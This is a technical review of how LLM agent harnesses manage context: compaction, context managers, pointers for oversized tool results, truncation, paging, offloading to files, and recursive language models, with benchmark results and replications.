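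*ACM* leaves only the timing to the agent, while a separate model call writes the summary. During training, a larger model reviewed the agent's runs. It inserted a compression where the agent was repeating itself, and replaced compressions that came too early with a search or an answer. Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.0% on BrowseComp-Plus as a plain ReAct agent, 63.5% with the tools, and 72.7% after training. Its average number of tool calls rose from about 20 to 46, so, as with discard-all, some of the gain probably comes from searching for longer.

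*ACM* calls its method lossless because the original messages remain on disk. The agent can still miss a detail, since it has to suspect that the detail exists before it can ask about it. But it can recover a fact that a bad summary left out, which isn't possible in MEMENTO once the window resets.

Training the acting model isn't always practical, because outsiders can't freely retrain a closed model such as GPT-5.5, and an agent trained for one harness may need new training for the next. An external manager avoids retraining the agent by editing the context it receives. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes one called AdaCoM, in which a 4-billion-parameter model can rewrite, merge or delete any message in the context before each step of the agent. This model is trained with a reward for the agent's success.

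| Who manages the context | Average accuracy of four agents on BrowseComp-Plus (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody (plain ReAct) | 24.2 |
| The agent, with a summary at every step | 22.1 |
| The agent, with a tool for pruning | 25.7 |
| AdaCoM, untrained | 22.0 |
| AdaCoM, trained | 33.6 |

The trained manager clearly helped, but the methods it was compared with had not been trained to manage context. The untrained manager did no better than the untrained agents, so the table is better evidence that training helps than that a separate manager does. Qwen3-Max scored slightly higher with its own pruning tool (37.3%) than with AdaCoM (36.7%).

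AdaCoM also learned to adjust the length of the context to the agent, leaving about 1,900 tokens on average for DeepSeek-V3, the weakest of the four, and about 7,000 for GLM-4.5-Air, the strongest. Weaker agents seem to need a short, clean context, while stronger ones can use more of the original text. A manager trained for one agent also helped another in 23 of 28 combinations, and worked best when the two agents were about equally capable. AdaCoM requires an extra model call at every step, and each edit makes part of the cache unusable.

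*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between the agent and a separate selector with only 0.6 billion parameters. The agent keeps a short list of what it has done, what is still open and what comes next, while the selector chooses which pieces of the original tool results to show. In one task, the agent looked up its coworkers' account details at step 9 and needed them at step 33 to send payments. The agent's list only had to include whom to pay, because the selector brought back the exact account numbers.

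This raised the average success rate from 62.4% with the full history to 75.7% across three benchmarks and three agents, including Claude Sonnet 5. The best rival method reached 69.0%. Success fell when the researchers removed the agent's list, so the selector alone didn't produce the full gain. The agents needed no training, but Li and colleagues trained a separate selector on successful runs from each benchmark, and it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

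Folio, the harness in which Ruan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve 66 of 75 LOCA-bench tasks, divides the work differently. The model ends its reply in each turn with a few lines on the outcome and the important facts. If it leaves them out, the harness uses the beginning of the reply instead. When the context needs shortening, a program builds a shorter one from these lines and a one-line entry for each tool call. Each entry has a label that the agent can use to reopen the full result.

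With the same model and an otherwise identical harness that used model-written summaries, the agent solved 54 tasks. A typical fold took 0.6 seconds, compared with 101 seconds for a summary. The model had no special training for this. It only had to write a few lines while the work was still in its context, and the harness handled when to fold and how to restore the originals.

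## One tool result larger than the window: a materials-science agent

When a single tool result is larger than the context window, the next request to the model is too long even if the harness deletes every earlier step. This can happen with ordinary business software. Oracle A-Team, a group at Oracle, describes a trial project in which an AI agent looked up customer accounts. The lookup returned every field of each account, with up to 500 accounts per page. The next request to the model failed because its messages totaled 1,245,073 tokens, over the limit of 272,000. The best remedy is to request fewer fields or smaller pages, but some tasks need the whole result.

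### Two million numbers

*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which one tool result is larger than the context window. A user names a molecule and asks for others with a similar electronic structure. The researchers, at IBM Research in Brazil, gave a ReAct agent two tools. The first takes a SMILES string, which describes a molecule in one line of text, and returns a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 numbers. The second takes such a grid and returns the most similar molecules. It needs all 2,097,152 numbers, so the harness can't cut or summarize the grid.

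The ordinary agent, running on the open model Llama 4 Maverick, called the first tool correctly. The harness then put the grid into the next request, which failed because it was too large. Labate and colleagues estimate that the run would have used 20.8 million tokens up to that point, about ten tokens per number and roughly twenty times the window of today's leading models.

Even if the window could hold the grid, the model could not pass it to the second tool. It would have to write out the whole grid again as an argument, and the leading models can write only about 128,000 tokens per request. The estimate of 20.8 million tokens includes the grid only once, so the second copy would add to it.

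In the other version, the model never saw any of the grid's numbers. The harness stored the grid in memory and gave the model a pointer, a short identifier that shows where the data is. The message also listed the result's two parts, `raw_grid` and `shape`. The model passed the pointer to `raw_grid` to the second tool, which received the full grid and found ten similar molecules.

### The wrapper around each tool

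The pointers work because the harness puts a wrapper around every tool. In outline, the wrapper does this:

```
wrapped_tool(arguments):
    for each argument that is a pointer:       # 1. resolve pointers
        replace it with the stored value
    result = original_tool(arguments)          # 2. run the unchanged tool
    if the result is large:                    # 3. store large output
        pointer = store(result)
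        return a message containing the pointer
    return result
```

The original tool receives ordinary data, so it needs no changes. Each pointer consists of the tool's name and a unique identifier, and if a result has several named parts, each part gets its own pointer. In the run that the paper prints, the harness stored even the short list of ten molecules, so the agent had to make an extra call to a retrieval tool before it could answer the user.

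The researchers also tested the method on a result that did fit in the window. The agent had to list the ingredients in a safety data sheet, using one tool to extract the text from a PDF and another to find the ingredients in that text. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Task | Method | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar molecules | Ordinary agent | 20.8 million (estimate) | did not finish |
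| Similar molecules | Pointers | 1,234 | 33.87 |
| Safety data sheet | Ordinary agent | 6,411 | 43.05 |
| Safety data sheet | Pointers | 842 | 11.05 |

With pointers, the agent used less than a seventh of the tokens on the data sheet and finished almost four times as fast. It probably saved much of this by not retyping the document as an argument for the second tool. Passing a pointer also removes the risk of copying errors, like the wrong sensor reading in LOCA-bench.

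The reported average of 1,234 tokens per run is hard to reconcile with the printed run, where the four model calls with usage figures took between 1,594 and 2,906 tokens each, or 9,665 in total. The paper doesn't explain what the average includes. The discrepancy makes the exact saving on the data sheet less certain, but it hardly matters for the grid, since 9,665 tokens is still only about one two-thousandth of 20.8 million.

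### When the model has to read the data

A pointer is enough when the model only has to pass data from one tool to another. If the user asked where in the grid the values are highest, the agent would need a tool that can locate them or a way to read part of the grid. Retrieving the whole grid from memory would presumably overflow the context window again. Labate and colleagues leave partial access to future work, along with converting stored data when the next tool expects a different format.

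Later systems have added some of this. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a model can write several tool calls at once and have a later call use a single field from an earlier result, such as the ID of the first event in a list. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a framework in which the model works with live Python objects instead of text copies. But to pick the right field or write a useful program, the model has to know something about what the data looks like.

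### Cutting the result

The simplest way to show the model some of the data is to cut the result to a fixed length, but this may remove the part the agent needs.

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this in an agent that diagnoses faults from records of activity in a Linux system. The agent's harness cut off any result after 6,000 characters, although the largest prompt in 720 runs filled only 5.75% of the window. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and all of these became invalid JSON, a text format that organizes data into named fields, because the cut fell in the middle of the structure.

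The tool always listed the fields in the same order, so the harness kept cutting off the same ones. When a result was cut, an early field still reached the model in 99.3% of calls, and a late one in 4.7%. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of every 60 faults when the evidence was in the early field, and 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the late one. This is consistent with the cuts causing the errors, but the faults with evidence in the late field may also be harder to diagnose.

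In a controlled experiment, Sehgal and colleagues compared complete results with cut ones. They arranged the fields so that cutting removed the faulty process from every listing. The agent still named it in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 when nothing was cut. It found the process by other routes, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 76. That process was easy to spot because it was the most active in the system. On data from a larger system, where the faulty process didn't stand out, the agent was right in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with cut ones. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

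A harness can at least cut between records, which keeps the JSON valid. Oracle A-Team's temporary fix adds accounts one by one until the next would bring the total to 20,000 characters. If the oversized response held 500 accounts, each averaged about 2,500 tokens, or 10,000 characters, so only one or two would have fit. If the first account were longer than the limit, the code would return an empty list, which looks like a search with no matches. Oracle A-Team advises telling the user whenever the results are incomplete.

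The model also needs to know when a tool result is incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose search tool returned 20 of 4,772 matching documents under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". The agent reviewed those 20 and moved on. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), agents treated five search results as the complete set even though the tool's description gave five as the maximum it would return.

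A notice in the result itself seems to work better, especially if it explains what to do next. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 518 results that a coding agent's harness had cut. When the notice suggested a next step, such as narrowing the search, the agent's next action was that kind of step 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the notice gave no advice. Only 50 notices gave no advice, and they may have come from different kinds of commands, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

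### Reading page by page

With paging, the harness keeps the full result and shows the model one part at a time. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the Toolathlon benchmark, describes a harness that cuts results at 100,000 characters and stores the original. The agent can search the stored text or read it in pages of 10,000 characters.

Typically, the agent fails because it never asks for the second page, as happened with the LOCA-bench agent that checked only the first 100 products. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, looked for requests for further pages in the logs of a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. They found none, even after results that exceeded the agent's budget. The finding did not hold in two other collections of logs, so agents evidently do request further pages sometimes.

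Petrova and colleagues gave five models a software problem and a list of files, and asked which file contained the relevant code. Better sorting put the right file at the top of the list in 70% to 72% of cases, up from 50%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 percentage points. The models could find the file anywhere in the list. If agents read only the first page of a result, a harness should therefore focus on getting the needed item onto that page, and its exact position there matters much less.

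Paging also doesn't reduce the total size of a result. Oracle's response would fill about 500 pages of 10,000 characters each, and an agent that read them all would still overflow its window.

### Short summaries and saved files

Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes two other methods, both used in the open-source coding agent OpenDev. The first summarizes each result in a fixed form for that type of tool. It replaces search results with the number of matches, a folder listing with the number of items, and a long command output with the number of lines. An ordinary program can write these summaries for results of any length, so no model has to read the full result.

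The drawback is that the developer chooses what to keep before knowing what the agent will need. "Command executed (312 lines of output)" is enough if the agent only needs to know that a command ran. If the command ran a set of tests, the agent also needs to know which ones failed, and the message doesn't include that.

The second method saves any output longer than 8,000 characters to a file. The model receives a preview of about the first 500 characters, the file's location, and a hint on how to search it. If the agent can start sub-agents, the hint is to have one explore the file. Otherwise, the hint is to search the file in small portions, because reading it all at once would produce another output over 8,000 characters, which the harness would again save to a file.

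Bui reports that a single test run could previously add 30,000 tokens to the context. Sessions used to last 15 to 20 turns before the window overflowed, and lasted 30 to 40 with both methods. These figures come from an account of OpenDev's development, so other changes may have contributed to the longer sessions.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) likewise recommends that every harness limit what the model sees but keep the full output available. It also warns that saved output may contain passwords or other secrets that the harness has failed to remove. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) suggests that the pointer to a file include the file's size and whether the file is complete, so that the agent can judge how much to load. The agent may still search for the wrong term, read an excerpt that lacks the line it needs, or never open the file.

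Agents often leave the file unopened. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 questions to answer with a chemistry simulator. The harness either put the simulator's report directly into the context or saved it to a file with a table of contents. When the harness saved the report to a file, three GPT models left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about a tenth.

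The GPT models usually read a second file instead, which they had told the simulator to create. It contained the same values with more digits. In one run, it listed a pH of 2.75065. The agent cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750, but the right answer was 2.751, as printed in the report. To check that saving the report to a file lowered accuracy, the researchers continued the same GPT-5.2 simulations both ways. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the context and 61.8% with it saved to a file.

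Telling the models that the report was the authoritative source helped, and GPT-5.2 returned to its original accuracy. Putting the report directly into the context whenever it was under 100,000 characters also helped, but telling the models to round correctly didn't.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger loss on 116 questions about long conversations. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, answered 93.1% correctly when keyword search results went into its context, and 55.2% when they went to a file. Newer models may be better at opening files, but there is little reason to make an agent fetch a result that fits comfortably in its window.

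### Filtering in code

The agent can also call its tools from a program that prints only what the model needs, as in the LOCA-bench experiments. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* explains how to do this with tools that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. In one example, the program fetches a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows and prints only five of them.

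The program's variables can also serve as pointers. Suppose an agent has to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. A program can pass it directly from one tool to the other. In the IBM task, a program could pass the grid to the second tool and also print its highest value, giving the agent the partial access that a plain pointer doesn't provide. However, the developer has to run code written by a model, which requires an isolated environment, resource limits and monitoring.

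Programs tend to fail when the model writes them without seeing the data. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about JSON results from services such as hotel booking and product search. They found that a description of the fields was often not enough. For example, the description might list a price as text without mentioning that every price began with "USD", so a program expecting a plain number would fail.

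A program can run normally and still return the wrong answer, with no error message to alert the agent. Almost all of the code written by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the two strongest commercial models in the test, ran without errors, so their wrong answers came mostly from faulty logic.

Code still beat reading the data directly for all 15 models when the task was to select or combine records. For looking up a single value, 10 of the 15 did better by reading. The programs were most accurate when the model could see the full result, but a shortened version was better than none. When a result doesn't fit, the harness can therefore show the model a few complete records before it writes the program. A small sample may miss rare exceptions, such as one price in euros among thousands in dollars, so the program should also print how many records it couldn't interpret.

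## Input larger than the window from the start: recursive language models and their rivals

When a user supplies more text than the window can hold, such as a thousand documents, the ordinary ReAct loop puts all of it in the first prompt, so the first call fails and the run ends. The harness can instead feed in the text piece by piece and have a model summarize it whenever the window fills. But the model then has to select what to keep from the early pieces before it receives the later ones. For example, if the question is where the winner of a contest went to school, and only document 800 names the winner, the summary of the first hundred documents may already have dropped the winner's school because nothing in them showed it was relevant.

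Researchers began building agents for long texts soon after ReAct. MemWalker, by Howard Chen and colleagues (2023), builds a tree of summaries that the model follows from the top down to the relevant passage. ReadAgent, by Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues (2024), shortens each page to its gist and lets the model reopen the pages it needs. MemGPT, by Charles Packer and colleagues (2023), gives the model functions for moving text between its context and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.

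### The input as a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the input out of the prompt altogether. The researchers, at MIT, call their method a recursive language model, or RLM. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session, and the model writes code to examine it. In outline:

```
start a Python session with the input in the variable "context"
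add a function ask_model(text), which the code can call
history = length of the input, its beginning, how to reach the rest
repeat:
    code = model(history)
    printed = run the code in the session
    history = history + code + length and beginning of printed
    if the code has set the variable Final:
        return Final
```

The session keeps its variables from one round to the next, so the model can store intermediate results in them. If the code prints long text, the model sees only the beginning. The model can also return a variable as its answer, so the answer can be longer than anything the model could write in one response.

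The root model, which writes the code, still has a growing history. If the harness limits each round to c tokens and the window holds K tokens, the model has at most K/c rounds. With GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per round, that makes 136 rounds. But the code in each round can call other models any number of times, so the root model's window doesn't limit the total amount of text they read.

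The variable works like the pointers IBM's agent used for oversized tool results, except that the code can also read the variable's contents, split them and send the parts to other models.

Suppose a company has 6,000 customer letters, three million tokens in all, and wants to know in which month customers complained most about late deliveries. An invented run might go like this:

```
Round 1
  print(len(context), context[0][:80])
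  Output: 6000  12 March. I ordered a lamp three weeks ago and am still waiting ...

Round 2
  months = []
  for i in range(0, 6000, 100):
      letters = "\n".join(context[i:i+100])
      reply = ask_model("Give the month of each letter that complains "
                        "about a late delivery, one per line.\n" + letters)
      months += reply.split("\n")
  print({m: months.count(m) for m in set(months)})
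  Output: {'March': 212, 'April': 97, 'January': 88, ...}

Round 3
  Final = "March"
```

The loop makes sixty calls, each with 100 letters, or about 50,000 tokens. Together the calls cover all three million tokens, while the root model's history grows by a few hundred. A program that searched for the word "late" would have missed the letter about the lamp. The counting is exact, but any errors in the sixty replies can carry over into the result.

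A recursive language model doesn't always read the whole input. In one BrowseComp-Plus run that Zhang and colleagues report, GPT-5, as the root model, received 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens and a question about a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It guessed the stew's name and the region from its own knowledge, searched for those words, and found a promising article. A call to a smaller model extracted a beauty pageant winner's name from it. Two more calls confirmed the name, and the run cost eight cents.

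### What a typical agent does differently

Zhang and colleagues contrast their algorithm with a more common design that has many of the same parts. It can run code, search for information and call other models, but it differs in three ways:

- It puts the user's input in the model's context, so it has to compact or fail when the input is too long.
- It has the model write out the final answer, which limits the answer's length.
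- It offers calls to other models as a separate tool that code can't use. The model has to write each request itself, so it can delegate a few tasks but can't run a loop over thousands of passages.

One of the agents they test, CodeAct (Xingyao Wang and colleagues, 2024), fits this description well. It is a ReAct agent whose actions are pieces of Python code, so it can process data with a program, but the user's input still goes into its prompt.

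### How difficulty grows with length

Input length affects the difficulty of some questions more than others. To find one sentence, a model needs only a single relevant passage, however much other text surrounds it. GPT-5 did this well even in long inputs, so Zhang and colleagues chose their four main tests to include harder tasks.

Two of the tests need a roughly constant amount of evidence. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a collection of program files, and the answer depends on a fixed number of them. BrowseComp-Plus asks search questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. For each question, the researchers gave the agent 1,000 documents, including the ones it needed.

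In OOLONG, the work grows in proportion to the input because almost every line affects the answer. The input is a list of thousands of general-knowledge questions, and the model has to classify each by the kind of answer it calls for, such as a place, a person or a number. The model might then have to say whether more questions call for a person than for a place. The categories aren't written in the data, so a word search can't find them reliably.

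The researchers made OOLONG-Pairs from the same data. The model must list every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked about a place or a number. A list of n users contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of users from 800 to 1,600 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 319,600 to 1,279,200.

A program can avoid most of this extra work, though. In all twenty OOLONG-Pairs tasks, the condition on each user depends only on that user's own questions, so a model can classify each question once and ordinary code can then form the pairs. The model's reading therefore grows in proportion to the input, while the list of answers can grow with the square of the input. One printed result contains 10,731 pairs, which would take a model roughly 100,000 tokens to write out.

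### What the comparison found

The table gives scores out of 100. All rows use GPT-5 except those for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1. In the RLM rows, GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls that code made. At depth 0, the code can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths it can start another RLM with its own Python session.

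| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Input length in tokens* | *23,000 to 4.2 million* | *6 to 11 million* | *131,000* | *32,000* |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with retrieval | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
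| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude Code | 12.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, input in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

For inputs that don't fit in the window, nearly all of the gain comes from offloading, which means storing the input outside the context. When the researchers put the documents in a file instead of the prompt, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, went from 0 to 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, and Claude Code went from 0 to 84.0. The RLM scored 88.0 without calls to other models and 91.3 with them, a difference of five questions out of 150, which could easily be chance. Compaction also avoided the overflow, but it scored 70.5, much lower than the agents that used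 offloading.

The results on CodeQA follow the same pattern. GPT-5 alone scored about as well as random guessing among four options, and both coding agents scored above 60 once the input was in a file. The RLM's four scores range from 58 to 66, but the test has only 50 questions, so the highest and lowest scores differ by four questions.

Model calls from code matter more when most of the input needs reading. On OOLONG, the RLM scored 36.0 without these calls (depth 0), below GPT-5 alone, and 56.0 with them (depth 1). Zhang and colleagues saw agents without the calls fall back on keywords to classify the questions. With 50 tasks, a 20-point gap is only just larger than chance would be likely to produce.

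On OOLONG-Pairs, the RLM's score rose with each level of recursion, from 43.9 when it couldn't call any other model to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0. This is the clearest evidence for recursion, although it comes from only twenty tasks. But GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 on these short inputs, so more than half of the total gain came without recursion. Much of that gain probably came from the RLM's ability to return a variable, because its program could build the long list of pairs. OpenCode also had its input in a file and could run code, but it scored only 4.8. The researchers didn't test an RLM that had to write out its own answer, so how much returning a variable helped is unknown.

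### Expensive runs and weak baselines

An RLM can be cheap because it reads selectively. On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM cost $0.99 on average at depth 1, while having GPT-5-mini read every document would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, if they had fitted in its window. On OOLONG, where most of the input needs reading, the RLM cost more than GPT-5 alone, averaging $0.43 compared with $0.14.

Costs varied widely between runs. The median RLM run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs that had trouble finding an answer pushed the RLM average above it. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. The calls ran one after another, which made some runs very slow. A harness can run the calls in parallel, but it still needs a limit on how many the model can start.

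Results with Qwen3-Coder, an older open model with 480 billion parameters, were less consistent. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, and its CodeQA score fell from 56.0 at depth 1 to 54.0 at depth 2 and 44.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, which were much more common in its code than in GPT-5's. At greater depths, the models it calls also write code, so they make the same errors. Syntax errors can't fully explain the results, because the same model's BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.7 at depth 3.

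Qwen3-Coder also used calls wastefully. In one OOLONG run, it wrote a function that called a model separately for every line. In an OOLONG-Pairs run, it built a complete list of pairs in its first round, repeated the work several times, and then wrote out a wrong answer instead of returning the list.

The compaction baseline was weaker than it might have been because, to save money, the researchers had GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, write the summaries and used GPT-5 only for the final answer. They found similar accuracy with GPT-5 as the summarizer on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, but they report no such check for the other tests. The Claude Code rows show what offloading did for Claude Code, but they are a poor basis for ranking it against the RLM because it used a different model.

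Current models also have much larger windows than GPT-5. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of *War and Peace* as about 753,000 tokens, which would fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.05-million-token window. The BrowseComp-Plus inputs would still be six to ten times as long as that window.

Belcak and colleagues argue that few tasks need a large window. A harness can turn any task with a long input into many short steps by storing the input and giving the model a tool for reading parts of it. A shorter context also makes each new token cheaper to generate. For three open models, serving with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as with a 16,000-token window. Users rarely notice, because most providers charge the same price per token at any context length.

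### Does recursion survive replication?

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple repeated three of the four tests with the same models. The table compares their results with the original ones, showing how many points the RLM's score changed when its code could call other models.

| Model and test | Original study | Apple's replication |
|---|---|---|
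| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the calls' effect changed direction between the studies for both models, so it is probably close to zero. The calls helped every time only on OOLONG, as would be expected if they matter mainly when most of the input needs reading. But the 20-point gain with GPT-5 shrank to 2.5 points. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't run OOLONG-Pairs, which had provided the strongest evidence for recursion.

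They conclude that recursion isn't the main source of an RLM's success, and propose a different use for the extra computation. Their harness has the model attempt the task eight times and keeps the attempts that reached the most common answer. It then picks one of these by combining the model's stated confidence with the length of its reasoning, on the theory that an uncertain model reasons for longer. With this method and no calls to other models, GPT-5 scored 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG. An ordinary RLM with such calls scored 59.5, 86.0 and 53.0.

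The comparison is uneven because the new method gets eight attempts and the RLM gets one. Alizadeh and colleagues match the methods by elapsed time, and the eight attempts run in parallel, but a user would pay for all of them. The gains show that choosing among several programs works well, but not that it works better than recursion for the same price.

Running an RLM also takes reliable software. *π²* (2026), a study of training data for long texts, used a public RLM package and reports that more than half of its RLM results were incomplete because the context overflowed. Moving the input out of the prompt doesn't prevent overflow if the harness then lets too much text back in.

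### When the input would have fitted

Offloading can lower performance when the model could have read the input directly. Alizadeh and colleagues found that on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than the same model with the full text in its prompt. It did relatively well on questions about code and structured data, and less well on documents and conversations, where the answer may depend on understanding the text as a whole.

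Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) is a small replication that tested two open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, on 20 samples per setting. When the models read a long text directly, both found a single fact in it every time. As depth-1 RLMs, they succeeded 85% and 90% of the time. DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds when reading directly to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, the task was to find some "magic numbers" hidden in the text, but the model returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training.

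On OOLONG inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 by reading directly, 60.0 at recursion depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1 with recursion, but Wang found that its direct answers had scored zero because they were in the wrong format, so the gain is a poor measure of how well the model understood the text. The smaller differences could be due to chance, because there were few samples and each was run only once.

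*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger test. It has four tasks that require careful searching and reasoning, and it tests GPT-5.6 Sol both directly and in several harnesses. In one task, the model has to find the five people out of 160 who meet every condition in a question. In another, it has to find 15 memos out of 700 that contradict facts established elsewhere. The model gets credit only for a completely correct answer.

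| Task | Read directly | Cost | RLM | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the people who meet all conditions | 58% | $0.69 | 44% | $0.66 |
| Find the contradictory memos | 44% | $1.17 | 92% | $7.23 |
| Trace a computation through 320 records | 94% | $0.65 | 76% | $1.47 |
| Find programs that do the same thing | 44% | $0.78 | 2% | $7.86 |

The RLM did better only on the memos, and even there a simpler harness, mini-swe-agent, beat it. Mini-swe-agent, which works with files through a command line, found the contradictory memos every time for $0.58 per attempt, less than a twelfth of the RLM's cost. It also had the best average over the four tasks, 68%, against 60% for direct reading and 53.5% for the RLM.

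In the last row's task, the model must find the five pairs of programs that behave the same among the 19,900 possible pairs in a collection of 200. Unlike in OOLONG-Pairs, no simple label on each program determines which ones match, so code can't form the right pairs from a list of categories. Each attempt cost $7.86, and the RLM was almost never completely right. Part of the drop from OOLONG-Pairs comes from stricter scoring, since OOLONG-Pairs gives partial credit, but recursion doesn't solve every problem about pairs.

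Less capable models gained more from a harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0% when it read the input directly and 38.5% with OpenCode. GLM-5.3 rose from 9.5% to 42.5% with mini-swe-agent. Direct reading is a sensible first choice for a strong model if the input fits in its window, but a weaker model may need a harness well before its window is full.

### Giving the helpers tools

At depth 1, the models that answer an RLM's calls can only read the text they receive. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) replaces these models with complete agents. The main agent writes a program that starts many sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent has its own context and files, can run code, and handles one or more entries from the input. They all write their results to a shared file.

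Lumer and colleagues tested this on 199 OOLONG questions with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. They compared their results with those Cao and colleagues had published for the same model, GPT-5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full input in the prompt | 59.2 |
| RLM | 64.4 |
| Codex, a single coding agent | 71.8 |
| Sub-agents started from a program | 81.4 |

The coding agent beat the RLM here, although it mostly classified entries by matching word patterns. Lumer and colleagues say coding agents take this shortcut because thousands of entries don't all fit in their context. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem with long game transcripts, which a single agent has to search for strings or print in selected parts. Sub-agents can read every entry and check their reading with code.

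The ten-point lead over Codex is larger than chance would explain, but Lumer and colleagues did not measure the cost of their runs. Starting an agent for every entry could cost far more than a single Codex run. The new method also got less accurate as the input grew, from above 90% on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens to 66.7% at four million, though each length had only about 15 questions.

### Learning to divide the work

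Two of the original researchers returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), which argues that an ordinary ReAct loop is too demanding for the model because its prompt contains the whole history. On a long task, the model has to choose its next action from a prompt unlike any it saw in training. An RLM can divide the same task so that each call gets a short, familiar problem, even if nobody trained the model on the full task.

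To test this, they trained Qwen3-30B on short tasks and measured it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. For example, they trained it on OOLONG with 32,000 tokens and tested it with 256,000. When they trained it as an RLM, its scores on the long versions rose along with its training scores. When it read the input directly, it often scored higher in training than the RLM but improved less on the long versions. An RLM that has learned to classify questions in batches can handle a longer list by running the same loop more times.

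They also compared harnesses on eight sets of long tasks. The table shows the average and three individual results for Qwen3.8-27B. The Python session in the third row makes no calls to other models and doesn't cut off long printed output.

| Harness | Average of eight | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG-Real | ExpertLongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Input length in tokens* | | *456 million* | *175,000* | *31,000* |
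| None (the model reads directly) | 30.5 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 58.2 |
| Pi, with the input in a file | 34.9 | 54.0 | 16.8 | 38.2 |
| Python session | 36.5 | 34.7 | 20.6 | 29.8 |
| RLM | 46.1 | 64.8 | 33.3 | 53.1 |
| RLM with further training | 58.5 | 64.9 | 43.2 | 71.2 |

The RLM had the best average of the untrained harnesses. On BrowseComp-Plus, it beat the plain Python session, which had no model calls, by 30 points, a far larger lead than in either earlier study. The agents searched the full document collection this time, which makes the task harder. But the plain session could also fill its window with its own printed output, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. On ExpertLongBench, where the inputs are short, direct reading beat every untrained harness.

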